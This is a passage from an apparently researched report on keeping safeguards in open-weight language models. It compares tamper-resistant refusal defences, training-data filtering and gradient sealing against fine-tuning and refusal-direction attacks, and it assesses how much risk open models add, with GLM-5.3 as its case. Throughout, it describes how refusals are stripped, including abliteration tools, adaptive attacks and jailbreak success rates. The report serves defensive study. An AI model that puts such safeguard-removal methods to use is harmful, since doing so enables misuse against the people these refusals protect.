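| Booster | 0.382 | 0.770 | 0.949 | 0.552 | 0.205 |
| LAT | 0.355 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.533 | 0.114 |
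| None | 0.504 | 0.847 | 0.949 | 0.470 | 0.145 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.517 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 0.459 | 0.086 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.527 | 0.419 | 0.395 |
| ReFAT | 0.696 | 0.847 | 0.961 | 0.292 | 0.147 |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is better than no defence when judged by average harm across attacks, but not when judged by worst-case harm. It reduced harm to 0.002 under one attack, but harm reached 0.862 under another, slightly higher than the undefended model's worst result.

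Across all eight models, INSEP's mean score was 0.80 when calculated from average harm and 0.74 when calculated from worst harm. The next-best defences were circuit breakers for average harm, at 0.56, and ART for worst harm, at 0.40. INSEP did less well on Mistral 7B, where harm averaged 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. Circuit breakers narrowly beat INSEP on worst harm there, but 38% of the model's answers with circuit breakers were incoherent. On Phi-4, INSEP raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 10% to 22%.

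### How a broken model can look safe

AMRA had the lowest harm in the table on both measures, but only 54% of its answers were coherent and 53% addressed the question. A harm classifier marks incoherent answers as safe because they can't help anyone do harm, so the harm scores alone don't show that AMRA is the best defence for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The problem was more extreme on Gemma 2 2B. AMRA's average harm there was just 0.007, which looks almost perfect, but only 19% of answers were coherent and 17% addressed the question. On the general-knowledge test, where guessing would give about 25%, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 28.5%. The combined score was

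(1 − 0.007) × 0.170 × (0.285 / 0.582) ≈ 0.083

compared with 0.660 for the model with no defence. When the team asked one AMRA model how to make a replica document for a prank, it produced a series of meaningless document headings.

Brugere and colleagues' results may understate how well AMRA can work. Truong chose settings separately for each model and reported a loss of only about five points of general knowledge on the larger Gemma 2 9B. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt AMRA from his paper, and its score on Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 0.42 to 0.74 when they searched for better settings. Only the behaviour measures gave them a reason to search.

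ART failed less obviously on Llama 3.2 1B. The model's answers were nearly always coherent, but about a third of those to harmless requests didn't address the question. It also responded to many harmful requests by saying it didn't understand them. The team followed up on 163 of these evasive replies by repeating the request or asking the model to continue, and none led to a harmful answer. The evasion did protect against misuse, but the model often claimed not to understand ordinary questions too.

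### What the INSEP test leaves open

INSEP's developers also designed the test, including the choice of attacks and the scoring formula. INSEP specifically trains against one of these attacks, which starts the model's reply with words of agreement. This doesn't seem to have decided the result, because without that attack INSEP still came first on seven of the eight models. On the eighth, Mistral 7B, it came second to ART by a margin too small to mean much.

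Poor settings may also have lowered the rival defences' scores. The team tried 100 versions of INSEP and four of its rivals on Qwen 2.5 7B. The best rival, a version of circuit breakers, reached 0.76, up from 0.46 with its default settings but still below INSEP's default score. DDO came out too late for the team to include, so the two newest approaches have not been compared directly.

Harmful fine-tuning is a more serious gap, and the team left it out of the ranking. In the short test mentioned earlier, on Llama 3.2 1B, harm was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. INSEP could stop someone who relies on a quick edit, which supports premise 4 better than most of the fine-tuning results do. But that person could instead fine-tune the model or download a copy that somebody else has fine-tuned.

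The test also did not include an attacker who fully adapted to INSEP. The attacks measured the refusal direction on the defended model, and one searched automatically for the best edit. But none used optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with undefended ones. Muhamed and colleagues found that repeated measurement raised success rates from a few per cent to around 60%, which is a reason to expect that a fully adaptive attacker would do better against INSEP.

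Brugere and colleagues tried one modest adaptation on Llama 3.2 1B, letting attackers measure the direction at more points in the prompt. Worst-case harm under three of the attacks rose to 0.328. It fell to 0.133 after they trained a version of INSEP to cover those points.

All these defences are of little use on a model that is already public. Truong says AMRA is pointless if an attacker can get the unprotected original. Muhamed and colleagues assume in their tests that the attacker can't get the original, and suggest that hosting sites could apply DDO to the models people upload, since it takes only minutes. This could protect a new model whose weights nobody else has yet, but it would do little for a copy of Llama 3, because an attacker could start from the original.

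## Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Most of the defences described so far try to keep a model refusing. Some open-weight safety researchers think this is the wrong aim. Refusal leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so anyone who removes the refusal gets the knowledge as well. An attacker can recover much less from a model that never learned the material. After getting past TAR and SEAM with training-free methods, Kuo and colleagues concluded that truly robust open-weight safety will require defences that eliminate harmful knowledge.

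Under this objection, the safeguards must still be in the weights. But if the objection is right, much of the effort that goes into refusal would do more good if it went into choosing training data.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in a model's usable dangerous ability before and after someone removes its safeguards. They estimate usable ability as

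usable ability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The WMDP questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The team also takes whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, which gives an answer even when the model would have refused. A more direct test would use dangerous questions with expert answers, but publishing such a test could be dangerous.

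The numbers in this table are invented to show how the measure behaves.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Compliance before removal | Compliance after removal | Usable ability before | Usable ability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Large | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Large, with filtered training data | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
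| Large, with durable refusal | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Large, never trained to refuse | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

The ordinary large model and the small one refuse equally often, but the large model has a bigger gap because it has more knowledge. Filtering shrinks the gap by lowering accuracy, and durable refusal shrinks it by keeping compliance low. The model that never learned to refuse has no gap, yet it is as dangerous as the large model with its safeguards removed. Anyone deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to know both the gap and the model's ability once its safeguards are removed.

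Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the intact models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, although the 70-billion-weight model complied much more often. After removal, compliance reached as much as 95%. The gap grew with size, but usable ability in the intact models stayed roughly flat, so a developer who tested only the version it planned to release would have missed the growth. The team found the same pattern in the Qwen 2.5 family.

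The accuracy figures probably overstate what the smaller models know. Guessing gets 25% of the questions right, so a model that knew nothing but complied 90% of the time would still have a usable ability of 0.225. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The smallest Llama model's 55% may therefore reflect little real knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless questions used in their place.

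### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could produce a model with little hazardous knowledge to recover. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. Some learned from all the text and others from a filtered version.

To build the filter, the team had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. The filter flagged any training document with at least two of these terms, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The stronger version removed every flagged document. The weaker version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier and removed only about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train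 a model.

The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of those it flagged were hazardous biology. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology.

They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, leaving out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

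The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but didn't restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Filtering has a clear advantage over TAR here, since training on unrelated material restored biology knowledge in TAR models.

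The full attack still took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That cost suggests finding data could slow an attacker, but this is unproven.

Filtering also did little when the missing information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using the summaries, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

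O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information with a search tool could read it without a model's help. This argument is good when the user needs a single fact. It is weaker when the hard part is understanding a dozen technical papers and working out how they fit together, which a capable model might do even if it had not been trained on the subject.

They also tried to make the filtered models misinformed rather than just ignorant by training them on false information about hazardous biology. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false documents made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

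### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI got a less encouraging result from gpt-oss-120b, a model it was about to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and could alter the model but not build one like it. They trained the model to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

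Refusals fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it always refused, and the altered model beat the approximate score for human experts. This suggests that the released model already had most of the ability needed for that test, but refusal had hidden it. On tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the altered model still scored below the experts even after training aimed at that skill, which suggests that it lacked part of the ability.

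In August 2025, OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued.

OpenAI tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about hazardous biology by reusing filters from GPT-4o and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To check whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared them. The two models had similar general ability, but OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's training data in the same way. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no visible effect.

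This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI halved some of the biology data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on a narrower subject. A model trained on 50 mentions of a fact instead of 100 may learn it just as well. The comparison with o4-mini is also less controlled, because the two models may have differed in many other ways.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, added random mistakes to a filter's decisions and found that even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. This suggests that thoroughness matters a great deal, so a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is, by itself, little evidence of protection.

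### Finer filters and suppression during training

Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a history article contains one paragraph about a disease, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove only the medical words. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

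Rathi and Radford estimated how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest model, it would take about 1/30 of the computing used to train the filtered model with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 with token filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from a few passages that the filter missed.

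Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made use of the discarded text. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting the most medical of them. Leaving out some details, the two kinds of training step are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × g(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × g(medical text)

Here θ is the weights, g is the gradient of the model's prediction error, and η sets the size of the step. Subtracting the gradient reduces the error, and adding it increases it. The constant c makes the suppression steps larger, usually by a factor of five. Training included one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps.

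The table shows how much medical text each model needed in later fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
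| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The growing advantage is promising, but the amounts of text are tiny. For the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of its original training text. Glarou and Jaggi say that fine-tuning eventually undid every method they tested.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 3,000 times as much text as the largest filtered model here, but the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of medical papers, and those predictions might improve quickly as the model picks up the papers' style. When Glarou and Jaggi tested models on medical questions after a longer attack, suppression still protected better than document filtering, but no better than token filtering.

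Shilov and colleagues handle filtering mistakes differently. They reserve a small part of the model's weights for the unwanted subject and let text labelled as being about that subject change only those weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. This also removes much of what the model learned from unwanted text that was never labelled, because the model tends to store that knowledge in the reserved weights too.

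They tried this on a model with 254 million weights, using Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject. An attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the lost biology, the same as with strict filtering. Only 13 million were needed after a common method of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. The main benefit over filtering was therefore keeping more useful knowledge for the same loss of biology. Training took about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

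### Gradient sealing

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* proposes a method for developers that have already trained a model and may not be able to afford to start again. Ordinary unlearning makes a model perform badly on a subject but does not stop it from learning the subject quickly later. Gradient sealing tries to block that later learning.

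The team first trains a temporary copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject and records which of its internal units become more active. They discard the copy and return to the original. Each selected unit receives an input u, and the learning signal passing through it is proportional to φ′(u), the slope of the unit's response. When u is very negative, the response is almost flat, so the slope is close to zero and little learning can pass through. The team therefore trains the original model with an added penalty

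average of max(0, u − τ)²

where τ is a negative threshold. If τ is −4, a unit with an input of −1 incurs a penalty of 9, while a unit at −5 incurs none. (These numbers are only an illustration.) Other terms suppress the model's current answers on the subject and preserve its normal abilities.

After a fine-tuning attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 34.1% with sealing, 34.8% with the best older method and 65.4% with no defence, so sealing added little to what the older method achieved. For cybersecurity questions, accuracy was 30.2% with sealing, 31.1% with the best older method and 43.8% with no defence. The attack lasted only 150 steps, far too few to show that sealing can match filtering.

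The team also tested whether sealing could stop models from learning facts about invented authors. On the largest model, with 9 billion weights, sealing reduced a measure of how much the model could reproduce from 91% to 45% when the defender had used the same examples as the attacker. When the examples were different, the figure was 93%, slightly worse than with no defence. A real developer won't have the attacker's data, so the second result is more relevant to an open release.

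### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still need to refuse, because an honest user would be better off with a refusal than with a false or nonsensical answer. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered medical questions with nonsense or confident falsehoods. One listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data, but how well it learns depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer other ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. Document filtering worked badly, and the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical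 ones.

The researchers suspect that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material, which is easy. But the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might not be able to teach such a model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

### Specialist biology

Filtering has its best chance of replacing refusal in specialist biology, because the dangerous parts depend on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents and that a model is unlikely to infer from general text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the usual safeguard for models trained on biological data. For example, the developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms from its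 training data, and the developers of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins.

Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering training data works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for some niche topics. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer can't be sure it has removed the right documents.

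Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users. A company that hosts its models could give a vaccine researcher the full version and everyone else a filtered one, but it can't limit access to an open model this way because anyone can download it. The researcher can put the missing papers in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but an attacker can do the same.

For an open release in this field, thorough filtering still looks like a better main defence than refusal because it has survived much longer attacks. Refusal is useful as a second defence, particularly against ordinary users who supply documents but don't alter the model. It is also cheaper for a developer whose model has already learned the material.

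### Cybersecurity

Hacking skills are much harder to keep out of a model by filtering its training data, because fixing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both require finding it first. A developer could remove texts about attacks, but a model that can read code, use a terminal and test its ideas may work out much of what those texts contain. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skills.

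In the gpt-oss tests, the original model never refused the hacking exercises, so removing its refusals could not help. Extra training on similar exercises improved its results only slightly, and the model solved none of the harder simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. Developers want to fix all of these for ordinary programming work, and newer models are much better at it. A filter aimed at hacking texts would do little to stop such progress from also improving a model's hacking.

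The cybersecurity result for gradient sealing is inconclusive because multiple-choice questions test what a model knows about hacking more than whether it can hack.

Refusal can depend on what the user asks for. A model can help find a flaw in a program but decline to write software that spreads through other people's computers, so filtering can't replace refusal here. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context still applies, since a security tester and a criminal may send the same request. Refusal is therefore only a partial safeguard, even before anyone tampers with it.

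### Abuse and harassment

Writing a threatening message to a former partner requires no specialist knowledge. Any model that can write a persuasive letter and predict what frightens people can do it, and removing those abilities would ruin the model for ordinary use. The developer can only change the weights to affect whether the model refuses.

Filtering out abusive text may even be counterproductive. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects in which models trained on less toxic text, and then given safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen more of it. In their own tests of some of these models, filtering did not consistently increase resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm, which don't depend on specific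 knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why filtering worked for biology and not for toxicity.

Image models are a partial exception, because their abilities depend more directly on the pictures they learned from. Casper and colleagues describe removing child sexual abuse material from training data as a widely accepted safety measure. They also ask whether harmful abilities can emerge from filtered data. An image model might combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures. Offenders already use open models to make child sexual abuse images. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders prefer these models because they can work offline, where there is little moderation.

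For abusive text, then, no other safeguard in the weights can replace refusal. Refusal that survives tampering would be especially valuable here, but self-destructive defences such as SEAM may not provide it, because a damaged model is good enough for someone who only wants insults or threats.

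## How much open-weight models add to the risk

In August 2026 Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company then let anyone download the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

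Premise 5 is that open-weight models are capable enough, and widely used enough, for their safeguards to matter. This depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models, but more on what they enable people to do that people couldn't do before.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Published estimates of the lag mostly fall between three months and a year, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure it.

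Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single capability score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best closed model scored no higher than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. Its previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

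Epoch AI used a lenient standard for catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but their margins of error overlap. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag would have been six months.

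Open models may lag closed ones by more than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, and the calculation leaves out models without enough public test results.

The lag also depends on the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On 70 short exercises, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer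 simulated networks than short exercises.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far open-weight models trail today's best model in capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) compared models on another general index, where the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

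The table includes two later results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
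| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, repeats the three-month figure and adds that the lag is shrinking, but Epoch AI's next estimate was slightly longer. AISI did find that the lag in hacking had shrunk from its range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. All these figures predate the closed models released in November 2026.

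How much open-weight models add to the risk varies even within hacking. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

For safety, the lag between open and closed models matters less than whether an open model can do a particular dangerous thing. If the lag stays at six months while closed models keep improving, open models will still gain each new ability six months after closed models do. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

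People with ordinary computers wait longer for the same capabilities, since they can't run a model as large as GLM-5.3. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. So the lag may be four months for a well-funded criminal group and a year for a teenager with a gaming computer.

### Counting modified models

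Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (published by WXXI News). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with any of several tags meaning that someone had removed the safeguards. The July count includes more tags, so comparing it with the May count doesn't show how much the total grew.

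The developer of a popular guardrail-removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. If the figures are right, the average model has about 3,700 downloads. They cover only one tool, and its developer has some interest in making it look popular.

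The rise from 600 to 6,000 is good evidence that removing refusals has become easier and more common, but it is a poor measure of harm.

- The site is very large. AI Forensics put the total at over 2.9 million models in July 2026, so the 6,500 were about 0.2% of it.
- One original can appear many times, as different people alter it or convert it to run on different computers.
- A tag is a claim by the person who uploaded the model. One uploader's altered GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests.
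- Nobody counts the copies that people alter at home and never share.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. One person may download the same model repeatedly, a company's servers may do so automatically, and people can fake the numbers. A listing that impersonated an OpenAI model reached about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before Hugging Face disabled it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports suspicions that most of these downloads were artificial. The files installed software that stole passwords and other data. Researchers found six more listings with similar code, including one labelled as an uncensored model, so some people looking for a model without safeguards may have become victims.

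The number of altered models may not matter much, because an attacker needs only one that works well. If Hugging Face had hosted 60 good altered models instead of 6,000, a determined attacker would have been almost as well off.

### Documented harm

Sexual abuse imagery is the clearest case. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. AI Forensics found models on Hugging Face built specifically to turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude images without their consent. Better refusals in language models would have done little to prevent these harms, because the models involved are mainly image models and people trained many of them for these uses.

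For text models, the public evidence is thinner. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes criminal services, some running on uncensored models, that write phishing emails, build fake websites and generate attack code. NPR reported that Alice, an AI security company, found a user on a cybercrime forum recommending a removal tool to somebody who wanted help with scam calls. NPR also reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. It doesn't say whether the model gave correct information or whether the person could have found it elsewhere.

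The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the harm is rare, because developers can't see how their models are used on private computers. *Beyond the Binary*, written in mid-2025, similarly argued that although catastrophic misuse had not been widespread, waiting for clear evidence before acting could be a serious mistake. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

### Defining marginal risk

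Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to estimate what open models add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. In its simplest form,

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

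A model that gives dangerous answers can still have a marginal risk near zero if people can easily get those answers elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues recommend working through six questions: what the threat is, how large the risk already was, what defences already exist, what evidence there is that open models add to the risk, how easily people can defend against the added risk, and what assumptions the analysis makes.

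GLM-5.3 is a useful case because several organisations have tested it.

When a browser maker fixes a security flaw, it may publish the changed code before it sends the update to users. Anyone who reads the change can learn where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users could get the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have to click only once.

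Skilled attackers could already find a flaw by studying its fix. The new risk comes from people who lack the skill or time to do this, and from experts who could now attack more targets.

Automatic updates protect most users once the new version arrives, but not in the days before that, and they don't protect people who have switched them off.

**Evidence that the release adds to the risk.** One way to judge the added risk is to compare GLM-5.3 with older open models, which attackers already had. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 difficult tasks at Anthropic, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded. This test was different from Epoch AI's, but it suggests that the older model would have been much less useful.

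The open-weight GLM-5.3 and the closed Claude Mythos Preview showed similar ability on ExploitBench, completing attacks in 50 and 56 of 410 attempts. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

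Claude isn't the only closed alternative to GLM-5.3, though. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.3 would add less risk if an attacker could get the same help from one of those models, but nobody seems to have tested this.

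**Ease of defence.** Browser makers could send fixes to users sooner after publishing them. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to search for flaws in their own software. By the time open models caught up, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

Experts ran these tests in controlled conditions, so the results don't show how many criminals could repeat them. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open models. But Fasano and colleagues note that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

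On this evidence, the release added a real but temporary risk, mostly to people and organisations that update slowly. A $1,000 attack that works for a few days is a serious tool for criminals, but far from catastrophic.

### What durable refusal would have changed

If GLM-5.3 had refused these requests and nobody could have removed the refusals, most of the added risk would have disappeared, along with some of the benefit to defenders. With current defences, refusals would probably have delayed a skilled attacker only briefly. They might have stopped people who rely on simple tricks, at least until somebody shared a copy with the refusals removed. The removal tool's developer says he stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

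Many developers of open-weight models put little effort into safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. AISI also found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open models. An attacker may have no refusals to remove from these models, so better tamper resistance would make no difference until their developers trained them to refuse.

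The risk an open model adds also depends on what is already public. Now that GLM-5.3 is out, another open model with the same hacking ability adds almost nothing to the risk, even if it never refuses. Durable refusal matters most in the first open model to reach a dangerous ability, and it stops limiting that risk once a rival releases an equally capable model without it. A single careful developer can therefore delay the risk for some time, but several would have to cooperate to achieve much more.

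Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound. Every release can look harmless if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, but ten releases in a row that each raise the risk by 5% would raise it by about 63% in total. They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each model on its own.

### Who benefits from open models

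A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can adapt one to a language that few companies care about. AISI adds that nobody can change or withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded, which makes it a dependable base for other software. Open models can also cost much less to run. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

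Independent research depends even more directly on open weights. The experiments that found the refusal direction required access to weights and activations, which outsiders don't have for Claude or ChatGPT. Because Qi and colleagues had the model, they could show that TAR was weaker than its inventors had reported.

Open models also spread power. When the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the doubts this raised about relying on American AI. A company in Brazil or Kenya that had built its products on an open model would not have lost access. Tse and colleagues, who come from two organisations, one of which sells open models, list competition and wider participation in governance among the benefits. They also cite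 Bengio and colleagues' view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

Some people have good reasons to want fewer refusals. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for catching criminals and for cybersecurity research. Police may use one to simulate a possible terrorist attack. The removal tool's developer makes the more political argument that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask, and that leaving unrestricted models to the powerful would entrench their power.

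Andy Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

### The case for safeguards before release

Most critics object only to opening the most capable models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open a model in stages as they show that it is safe, and that they withhold or restrict models that nobody can show to be safe.

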